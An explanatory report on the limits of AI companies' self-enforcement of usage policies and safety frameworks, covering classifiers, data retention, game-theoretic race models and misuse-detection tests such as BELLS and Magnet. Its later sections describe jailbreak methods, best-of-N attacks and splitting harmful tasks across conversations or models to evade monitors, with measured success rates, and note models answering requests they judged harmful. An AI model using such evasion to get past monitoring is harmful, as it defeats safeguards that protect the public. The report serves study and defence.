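# Why AI labs cannot monitor or enforce their own safety policies alone, and what external enforcement would require

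## What AI safety policies promise and how they are enforced today

Companies that train advanced AI models publish two kinds of safety rules. A usage policy lists what people may not do with a model, such as committing fraud or planning an attack. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test its models for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. The companies write both sets of rules. Laws in California and the European Union now cover some of the same matters, but the companies still do most of the daily work of enforcing the rules, which includes spotting breaches and deciding how to respond.

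### Usage policies and safety frameworks

Usage policies grew out of the terms of service that online businesses attach to an account. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, forbids using its services for threats, harassment, terrorism, weapons development and property destruction, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). It also forbids attempts to get around its safeguards. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) also forbid more ordinary conduct, including academic dishonesty, spam, political campaigning, and automating high-stakes decisions about matters such as housing or credit without human review. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a comparable policy.

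Safety frameworks are newer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 19 of that year, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December.

A framework consists largely of if-then promises. The company defines a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk, and commits to certain safeguards if a model reaches it. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can meaningfully help someone with only a basic technical background create a known threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it would enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous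 new threat. OpenAI promises safeguards for these models during development too, whether or not it plans to release them.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of oversight. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

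Governments encouraged these promises before legislating. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models internally and externally before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Neither set of commitments carried a penalty for breaking them. California now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and OpenAI (2026) has issued a separate document explaining how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice.

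### Enforcement against users

Enforcement of a usage policy usually begins with a classifier, a program that labels a request, an answer or an account as probably harmful or harmless. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers built from versions of Claude itself. Several run at once during a conversation, each looking for one type of harm. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to write malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer. The classifiers process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so Anthropic must limit the computing power they use. It must also limit false positives, the harmless requests that a classifier flags.

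Some misuse is visible only across many interactions. When monitoring computer-use tools and possible cyberattacks, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries for a whole account. This can expose an automated propaganda campaign in which each request looks innocent on its own.

Trained staff at OpenAI then read the flagged exchange, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behavior over time. They may dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation or find a violation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists sanctions that include warnings, limits on sharing content, and restricted or terminated access. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal to OpenAI itself.

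Occasionally the company reports a user to the police on its own initiative (a law-enforcement referral). OpenAI does so when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It applies the criteria flexibly because a person planning violence may never mention the target, the means and the timing in a chat. US law does, however, require providers to report child sexual abuse material.

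Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed about 52,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic reversed about 1,700 bans, roughly 3 percent of the number appealed. The ban total includes accounts that breached commercial terms or the rules on which countries Anthropic serves, so it does not measure how many users were dangerous, or how many people misused Claude without Anthropic noticing.

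### Who decides whether a company has met its own framework

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that assess the dangers of its models and explain why it is going ahead with them. Sometimes the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board, must then give their approval, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Since April 2026 the Trust has also had the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This makes the people who judge a model somewhat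 more independent of the people who build it, though the Trust remains part of Anthropic's structure.

The company also controls the text of the framework. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy "voluntary", and the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 was at least the ninth in under three years. Companies have good reason to revise these documents, since methods of testing models change quickly, but they can also use revisions to weaken promises they find inconvenient.

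OpenAI applied its framework in August 2026, when it concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and extended its monitoring, which used computing power equal to roughly a fifth of what it was monitoring. A security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face also prompted these steps.

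The episode is evidence that a company can restrain itself at real expense. It also shows one organization filling every role, since OpenAI ran the tests, interpreted them, chose the length of the pause and announced that it would revise the framework.

### What a provider can see

How much misuse a company can detect depends on how users reach its model. The company sees the most when they use its own app. Anthropic, for example, keeps users' messages and Claude's answers from its consumer products, so it can examine an account's history as well as a single message.

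Even there it sees only the conversation. *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, uses phishing to illustrate the problem. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a link in it. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write anything usable for phishing would have to refuse to write emails.

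Businesses usually connect their own software to a model through an API. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these may contain prompts, answers and the output of its classifiers. But the account belongs to the business, and the people typing may be its customers, in which case OpenAI can read a suspicious message without necessarily knowing who wrote it.

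Many businesses use the same models through a cloud company, which runs a copy on its own machines. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers this through a service called Bedrock. AWS says the models' developers cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and answers. For two of Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS by default keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its employees may read what the classifiers flag. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* rules out sharing the retained material with the developers. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, OpenAI likewise cannot see the prompts sent to its models, and Microsoft employees do any human review. Approved customers can have the storage and human review switched off, although automated checks may continue. Developers therefore depend on the reseller to notice when someone misuses their models through these services.

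Some customers, especially in regulated industries such as banking and health care, want contracts under which the provider keeps none of their content. OpenAI calls this zero data retention. Automated checks still run, but they are applied to each interaction separately, and OpenAI's staff cannot read the exchange afterward. The customer becomes responsible for making sure its own users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, and it can withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers to investigate or prevent severe risks.

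Judging each interaction separately can miss best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. The whole series is easy to recognize, but a single variation may attract little notice. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives this as one reason for a stricter rule that took effect on June 9, 2026. The rule requires 30 days of data retention for the company's most capable models on every platform, including for customers who previously had no-retention terms.

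Many regulated businesses found Anthropic's data-logging rule hard to accept, and OpenAI offered them an alternative, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published in August 2026, previews a system that searches for patterns across stored interactions while the customer controls the storage or the encryption keys. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a problem.

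Anthropic announced its own version in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design in which monitoring data can stay in the customer's cloud account and warnings go to the customer's staff. The design does not require review by Anthropic employees. Until it is available, eligible customers can again use some of the covered models without retention. *Covered Models* (2026) adds that real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic and that Anthropic may withdraw the exception.

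Anthropic thus softened its rule for some customers within three months, after consulting more than 100 of them on the new design. It says the design preserves the ability to detect misuse across sessions and accounts. That seems plausible when a bank is trying to catch a thief using an employee's login. It is less reassuring when the customer itself is misusing the model, because the warning then goes to the wrongdoer.

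Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot see how it is used. A cloud company that hosts one could still monitor its use, but AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight models from the retention it applies to OpenAI's other models. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in AI as Normal Technology proposed requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Such a rule would cover hosting companies but would hardly affect someone running a model on a private computer.

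### Two claims and five requirements

Critics of these arrangements argue that a single company sees too little, and has too little power, to stop people misusing AI. They also argue that a company under competitive pressure cannot reliably keep its own safety promises. The companies partly concede the point about misuse. OpenAI has written that "no AI lab can address emerging risks alone", and Anthropic has called the task "too important for any one organization to tackle alone". Such statements are easy to make, and they don't specify who else should have authority.

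"Cannot" is a strong word in both claims. The claim about misuse is too strong if a company regularly finds and stops serious misuse by itself. A costly pause that a company imposes on itself would likewise be evidence against the claim about competition. A weaker claim could still be true, namely that companies sometimes do these things, but outsiders cannot know when they will or force them to.

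Whether a company, an industry body or a government is in charge, enforcement needs five things:

- A standard: a rule clear enough for different people looking at the same facts to agree on whether someone has broken it. A promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk leaves much to judgment.
- Access to information: the enforcer must be able to see the conduct that the rule covers. For a usage policy this means records of use, which may sit with a cloud company or a customer. For a safety framework it means test results and internal decisions.
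- An independent check: someone who does not profit from a favorable answer must be able to examine the evidence and publish or act on a different conclusion.
- A penalty: breaking the rule must cost more than it gains. A ban does little to a user who can open another account, and a voluntary framework imposes no fine on the company that departs from it.
- Coverage of every relevant developer: if the rules bind only some companies, users can take their business to the others, and the companies that comply may lose ground to those that do not.

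## Theory: what one company can see and what competition lets it do

A company may fail to enforce its rules because it cannot tell who is breaking them, or because rivals gain when the company holds back. This section uses probability theory to examine detection and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to examine competition. The worked examples use round numbers for illustration and do not estimate any real company's performance.

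### Finding a few dangerous users among many

Suppose a provider has a billion users and one in a million is dangerous. Its classifier flags 90 percent of the dangerous users and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 999,999 | 998,999,001 | 999,999,000 |

Only about one flag in 1,100 identifies a dangerous person, even though the classifier is rarely wrong about any given person. There are so many harmless users that even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. Overlooking the base rate, which is the share of dangerous people in the whole population, is called the base-rate fallacy.

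Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, gives the chance that a flagged user is dangerous:

chance = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of dangerous users that the classifier flags, and f is the false positive rate. Raising d to 100 percent would add only 100 people to the 900 dangerous users already flagged and would not reduce the million false positives. For half of the flags to be correct, f would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in 1.1 million.

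Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches for hackers. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, about twenty of them left by intruders. If the software caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop paying attention to the alarms.

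*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) points out that misuse is rare in the world but common in benchmarks built to study it, so the same arithmetic makes test scores hard to interpret. The paper compares classifiers by how much misuse each one catches while wrongly flagging fewer than 10 percent of harmless cases. That is a sensible way to rank classifiers, but a false positive rate of 10 percent would flag 100 million harmless people in the example above. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions, adjusts its scores to a base rate of 8 percent, taken from an estimate of how many user queries are malicious. At that base rate, about 99 percent of the example classifier's flags would be correct, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent at a base rate of one in a million.

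Error rates per message and per person can also differ widely. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless messages, someone who sends a thousand of them has a 63 percent chance of at least one false flag.

However, about 46 people working full time could review the million flags in a year if each flag took five minutes. Anthropic already acts on this scale, having banned 1.45 million accounts in half a year.

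Reviewers can also look for a second signal. A second check with the same error rates as the classifier, but whose mistakes were independent, would leave 810 dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones, so nearly half of the remaining cases would be real. A third check would leave 729 dangerous people and one harmless person, but by then the provider would have missed 271 of the original thousand dangerous people. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a related approach to hackers, in which a company waits for further signals before responding, instead of acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Extra checks help less when their mistakes overlap, as they may for a novelist researching poisons, who could look suspicious to every check.

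Base rates therefore limit some responses more than others. A provider can automatically refuse a suspicious request with little inconvenience to a harmless user, but it could not sensibly report a million innocent people to the police. Handing the job to a government would not solve this problem, since an agency with the same records would face the same false positives. An outsider improves detection by adding information the provider lacks, such as what the same person did on another service.

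### Users who move to another provider

A provider that catches a dangerous user can close the account, but the user can open another with a competitor. Suppose five providers offer similar models and share no information, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of stopping a particular user. The chance that all five stop the user is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, so a user who tries all five gets through somewhere about 41 percent of the time. If the first ban applied to all five providers, the user would have only one attempt and would succeed 10 percent of the time.

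The 41 percent figure assumes that a user's attempts at different providers are independent, and it could be too high or too low if they aren't. Providers may use similar classifiers, in which case a disguise that fools one may fool them all. At the extreme, the same 10 percent of users get past every provider, the other 90 percent get past none, and sharing bans achieves nothing. But a user may also learn from each failure and do better at the next provider, which would raise the figure.

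Users can also look for the weakest provider. If one of the five stopped the user only half the time, the chance of getting through somewhere would rise to 67 percent without shared bans. Even if every provider enforced the others' bans, a user who started with the weakest provider would succeed half the time. Sharing bans is therefore a poor substitute for a minimum standard that every provider has to meet.

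The 10 percent figure also assumes that the other companies recognize the banned person. If that person could avoid recognition half the time by using a new name and payment card, their overall chance of success would be about 25 percent. Bans also can't stop someone from running an open-weight model at home.

Sharing bans also makes mistakes worse for harmless users. If each provider wrongly bans 0.1 percent of them, a person who uses all five has about a 0.5 percent chance of at least one wrongful ban. If bans are binding across providers, that person loses all five services instead of one, and this would happen to about five million people among a billion such users. Providers could limit the harm by sharing warnings instead and having each company check the evidence itself, but they would lose some of the protection of a binding ban.

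### Why a company might drop a safeguard

Finding misuse is of little use to a company if competition keeps it from acting on what it finds. Suppose two companies each decide whether to keep a costly safeguard, such as a long round of testing before release. The first number in each cell is the outcome for company A and the second is for company B. Higher is better.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
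|---|---|---|
| A keeps the safeguard | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the safeguard, A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops the safeguard, A gets 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. A does better by dropping it in either case, and B faces the same choice. Both companies therefore drop it and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies may sincerely want the safeguard, but promising to keep it doesn't change these payoffs.

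A penalty changes the payoffs. Whatever its rival does, a company gains exactly 1 by dropping the safeguard, so it does better to keep the safeguard if the expected penalty is above 1. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The fine therefore has to exceed 10 if inspectors catch one violation in ten, but only 2 if they catch half. At the lower detection rate, a company that gained $100 million by skipping a safeguard would need to face a fine of more than $1 billion. The first AI safety laws carry fines, but a company can still expect to profit from a violation if the fine is below this threshold.

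The calculation assumes that the company can pay, since a fine beyond its means deters no more than bankruptcy would. It also assumes that both companies face the penalty. If only A faces it, A keeps the safeguard and gets 1 while B drops it and gets 4, which leaves A worse off than with no penalty.

### Models of AI safety races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal version of this argument. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind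 who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already has a 1/n chance of winning, so the cut also costs it ε/n in added risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

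s = μ ÷ (e × n)

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one-half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams each choose one-fifth, and disaster follows 80 percent of the time. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger altogether.

Information can also make the race more dangerous. If the two teams in this example learn their own skill levels, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, and it stays at 67 percent if they also learn each other's. A leader that sees a close rival has a reason to take more risk. Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. For example, when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then likely to be a skilled team that doesn't need to take risks.

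This model has a finish line and a single prize. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to continuing competition between companies. They argued that a company improves its expected place in the market when it moves money from safety to speed, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. They also asked why competition does not erode safety standards among drug companies, which gain from an early launch too. They answered that regulation, liability and market pressure make safety failures more expensive in established industries. On this account, competition leads to poor safety only where nobody has set a high enough minimum standard.

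The number of competitors also matters in newer work. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In some versions of the model, consolidation can therefore improve welfare, which is awkward for governments that also want more competition.

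Some behavioral evidence is consistent with this theory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified race and could choose safe or unsafe development. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Participants in an experiment have far less to lose than a company does, but the result suggests that a lagging company deserves particular attention, even if the leader has the more dangerous model.

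### Judging one's own compliance

A penalty works only if someone establishes that a violation happened. When the company makes that judgment itself, it partly controls its chance of getting caught, and if that chance is zero, a fine of any size won't deter it.

*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) raises a similar objection to the companies' safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's own AGI Safety Council, for instance, reviews how the company applies its framework. The companies also set different thresholds. Version 1.1 of Meta's framework required safeguards only once a model had every ability needed for a particular threat, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act on a partial warning. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without adequate ones.

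The conflict of interest exists even when everyone is honest. Suppose that releasing a model is worth 1 to a company, but if the model is unsafe, the company loses 10 and everyone else loses 90. The company gains on average from a release if the chance that the model is unsafe is below 10 percent. If the decision counted everyone's losses, the limit would be 1 percent. An employee who correctly puts the chance at 5 percent could in good faith recommend a release that an equally competent outsider might refuse. In practice the evidence is also ambiguous, and people under pressure to release a model have reason to interpret it favorably.

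Ayobami accepts, however, that companies are currently better placed than regulators to test their own models. An independent evaluator who lacks technical skill or access to the models may make worse decisions than a biased insider.

### When self-restraint can hold

The simplest prisoner's dilemma is played only once, but AI companies release models repeatedly and can respond to one another. Suppose the two companies play the earlier game repeatedly, and each keeps the safeguard until the other drops it, then drops it for good. A company that cheats gains 1 in the current round and loses 1 in every later round. Let δ be the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff in this one. The threat of retaliation is enough to prevent cheating if δ is at least one-half.

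That calculation assumes that the rival notices immediately. If the rival takes k rounds to notice, the cheat gains 1 in each of those rounds before the losses begin, and restraint requires δ^k to be at least one-half. With δ at 0.9, restraint survives a delay of six rounds but not seven. Restraint also fails if a company expects a lead so large that later rounds no longer matter. Askell and colleagues raised this possibility for very rapid progress, which would leave customers, courts and competitors little time to respond.

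In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out the conditions for a continuing race between two profit-maximizing firms. Each firm chooses a speed of advance between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed g. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does.

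The result depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either can be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and permanent racing by both firms is not.

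With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing themselves together. But a firm with a small lead would get a value of 0.3396 if it slowed down alone while its rival kept racing, against 0.3448 from racing immediately, so it races even if it understands the danger.

Even the favorable result counts only harm to the firms. If a disaster would kill many people but probably leave the developer in business, the hazard to its profits could be below the lower boundary even though the danger to the public was enormous. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took account of losses to society. Liability could give them a reason to do so.

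Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases an AI model can build a lead before its rival responds. In the economic model's middle range of risk, if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, firms keep holding back only if the delay before a rival can respond is short enough. An outside evaluator that tracks development inside the companies could shorten that delay. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by the same two economists, fast detection similarly reduces what a firm can gain by continuing after its rival has stopped.

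This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases danger, but teams in their 2013 model choose their safety levels only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to hurry. In the 2026 models, firms can respond to each other over time, so if one breaks an understanding, its rival may stop holding back. An inspector might do most good by confirming that a company has kept its safeguards without telling competitors how advanced its AI is.

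Shared danger can make keeping the safeguard the better choice even when the companies meet only once. In the two-company example, suppose each company expects to lose 1.5 from a disaster whenever at least one of them drops the safeguard. If both keep it, they still get 3 each. If one drops it, that company gets 2.5 and the other gets −0.5. If both drop it, each gets 0.5. A company now does better by keeping the safeguard if its rival keeps it, whereas in the original prisoner's dilemma it did better by dropping it whatever its rival did. Dropping it is still better if the rival drops it. This is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is stable once each side trusts the other. With these payoffs, a company does better on average by keeping the safeguard if the chance that its rival will keep it is above two-thirds.

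*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument about a race to build superintelligence. If disaster is as bad as victory is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster exceeds 50 percent. That threshold falls to 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay concludes that verification and assurance would be the hard part of an agreement. That weakens the case for heavy fines and strengthens the case for inspection, because each side needs a reason to believe the other will keep the agreement.

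Liability works like a fine, except that a court or the injured person takes the inspector's place. Askell and colleagues argue that it can reduce what a company gains by neglecting safety, but that some harms are too spread out to trace to one company and a catastrophe may cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Reputation is a similarly limited incentive, because a company that releases a dangerous product can lose customers and bring stricter regulation on the whole industry, but will bear only part of the cost this imposes on its competitors.

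Customers can also pay for safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. For example, a travel agency will pay more for a safer model because its reputation suffers if its chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. This gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even if it bears none of the damage. But the provider shares the benefit with its customers when they negotiate a price, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. In Tsoy's model, a mandatory minimum raises safety investment, although a strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider from the market.

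Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks by design. Business customers have less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, and they may even oppose such protection, as when regulated businesses resisted Anthropic's rule on keeping their data. Customers also need to know which AI model is safer. Askell and colleagues compare them to airline passengers, who cannot inspect the software that flies the plane.

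Industry self-regulation can supply some of this information and punish members that cheat. Askell and colleagues suggest that it may need the backing of a government regulator's sanctions, and note that the nuclear power industry's scheme has a stronger record than the chemical industry's. They also warn against treating companies as if they cared only about profit. Employees and executives may refuse to do something dangerous even when it would be profitable, and constantly telling them that competition leaves them no choice could weaken that resistance.

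### What the models leave open

Theory cannot settle which of these games AI companies are playing, because that depends on how much a lead is worth and how much of a disaster's cost a company expects to bear. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may bring little advantage in AI, and that later entrants to a market often do better because they can learn from the leader. If so, the pressure to drop safeguards would be weaker than the two-company example implies.

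Observers cannot identify the game from a company's restraint either. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 could reflect fear of a disaster that would hurt OpenAI, concern for its reputation, or a sincere wish to avoid harm. How OpenAI would respond to a rival that refused to pause depends on which motive it had. Real safeguards also vary in degree, and if a promise is vague, competitors may disagree about whether a company has broken it or when to retaliate.

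For misuse, the uncertain quantities are how many users are dangerous and how much providers' mistakes overlap. Tests can measure how often a classifier misses known examples, but no company's count of banned accounts includes the dangerous users whom every provider fails to notice.

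## How much misuse one provider detects: tests and service records

To test a detector, researchers collect harmful and harmless examples, run the detector on all of them and count its mistakes. AI companies' service records are less tidy but describe real users.

### Tests on single requests

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduced BELLS, a test for programs that screen what people type into a chatbot. The researchers collected 990 plainly worded requests covering 11 kinds of harm, including fraud, hacking, disinformation and weapons of mass destruction, and sorted them into harmless, borderline and harmful. GPT-4 suggested the labels, and two AI safety experts had to agree before a request counted as borderline or harmful. The researchers then produced more than 5,000 jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a safeguard, for example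 by writing them in code or placing them inside a story.

They tested five specialized screening products and asked six general-purpose AI models whether each request was harmful. The table gives the results for seven of the eleven systems.

| System | Plain harmful requests caught | Disguised harmful requests caught | Harmless requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general model) | 87% | 87% | 1.5% |
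| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general model) | 79% | 90% | 6.2% |
| Mistral Large (general model) | 87% | 64% | 10.6% |
| NeMo (screening product) | 86% | 80% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard (screening product) | 67% | 78% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard (screening product) | 5% | 55% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard (screening product) | 0.2% | 80% | 0.0% |

The headings of the two catch-rate columns appear to be swapped in the paper's summary table. The order here matches the paper's text and its separate results for each kind of harm.

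LLM Guard caught most of the disguised requests but almost none of the plain ones, so it had apparently learned to recognize disguises instead of harm. GPT-4, given only a simple instruction, had the best overall score. Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that general ability matters more for detecting misuse than specialized training. Their title refers to the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods with more computing power tend to beat hand-built ones.

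Detection also depended on the kind of harm. The six general models caught every plain request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but at most 30 percent of the harmful requests for expert advice. If the researchers spread their requests evenly across the kinds of harm, each of these figures is based on only about 30 examples.

Models also answered requests that they could recognize as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30 percent of the requests it had classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A provider could prevent many of these answers by having the model check each request first. The provider would have to pay for the extra computing, and with Mistral Large it would also refuse about one in ten harmless requests.

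These percentages describe models from 2024 and early 2025, and today's models are much more capable. The test also used single text requests, without the rest of a conversation or the model's answer. More importantly, Mariaccia and colleagues had no access to the monitoring systems that companies such as Anthropic use internally, and they found no general public evaluation of those systems. Poor results for a product on the open market are therefore weak evidence of how well a leading AI company protects its own service.

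Outsiders know these internal systems mainly from the companies' descriptions. Constitutional classifiers, one of Anthropic's methods, are language models trained on artificial examples that other models generate from a written set of rules. Anthropic reported strong results from its own evaluations, but the classifiers were not available for BELLS. According to Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, a later version needs less computation because a small model checks each new message against the conversation so far, and a larger model runs only when the small one finds something suspicious.

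Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) outlines the company's classifiers but omits their error rates. Without those rates, a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic's system performs about as well as GPT-4 did in the BELLS test, far better, or worse on the requests that matter most.

### Harmful work spread over several conversations

A user can also ask for the parts of a harmful project in separate conversations, each of which looks innocent. Isak and Dressman tested how well models resist this and then how well a provider could detect it.

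The first part consisted of 1,080 trials on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The harmful goals were a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon. An attempt counted as successful if the models supplied at least half of the items on a checklist for the finished product. On average, attempts succeeded 18.7 percent of the time when the whole task was in one request, 26 percent when it was spread over one conversation, and 37.4 percent when it was spread over separate conversations.

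Spreading out the work made little difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, supplied none of the items on the incendiary weapon checklist in any trial, and when a model refuses reliably, there is less misuse to detect.

The detector, Magnet, keeps a running inventory of the attack components each user has obtained from the AI. Experts first list the components that each attack requires. After each conversation, a language model checks which of these the AI supplied and adds them to the user's inventory. Magnet flags the user when the inventory contains a large enough share of the components for any one attack. It ignores the reasons people give for their requests, since anyone can claim to be a student or a security researcher.

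Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each conversation separately. The other, a compression detector, selected the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judged those together. The paper reports its results as percentages, all of which fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios. On that assumption, the counts were:

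| Detector | Attacks caught, out of 168 | Harmless scenarios wrongly flagged, out of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 |
| Compression detector | 121 (72.0%) | 7 |
| Magnet | 126 (75.0%) | 6 |

Looking across conversations caught about two-thirds more attacks, but it also doubled false alarms, from about 1.8 to 3.6 percent of the harmless scenarios. These rates are uncertain because there were so few false alarms. Attacks would also make up far less than half of a real service's traffic.

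Most of the improvement came from using the user's history at all, since Magnet caught only five more attacks than the compression detector. Magnet's advantage was greater when the researchers cluttered a user's history with repeated material. In the most cluttered histories, it caught 66 of 100 sampled attacks, compared with 43 for the compression detector.

These results help explain why AI companies and their business customers argue about data retention. A provider that deletes every conversation and judges each one separately is in the same position as the weakest detector tested. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would let it use something like Magnet, at least for attacks that take less than a month.

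Magnet can only find attacks whose components an expert has already listed, and Isak and Dressman studied just two attacks. They also assumed that the attacker used one account and models from one company, and did not change tactics to avoid detection. A provider might link several accounts through a shared payment card, device or internet address, but Isak and Dressman left this for future research. Jones and colleagues showed in 2024 that people can also divide a harmful task among several models so that no provider sees all of it.

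### Bans and appeals at Anthropic

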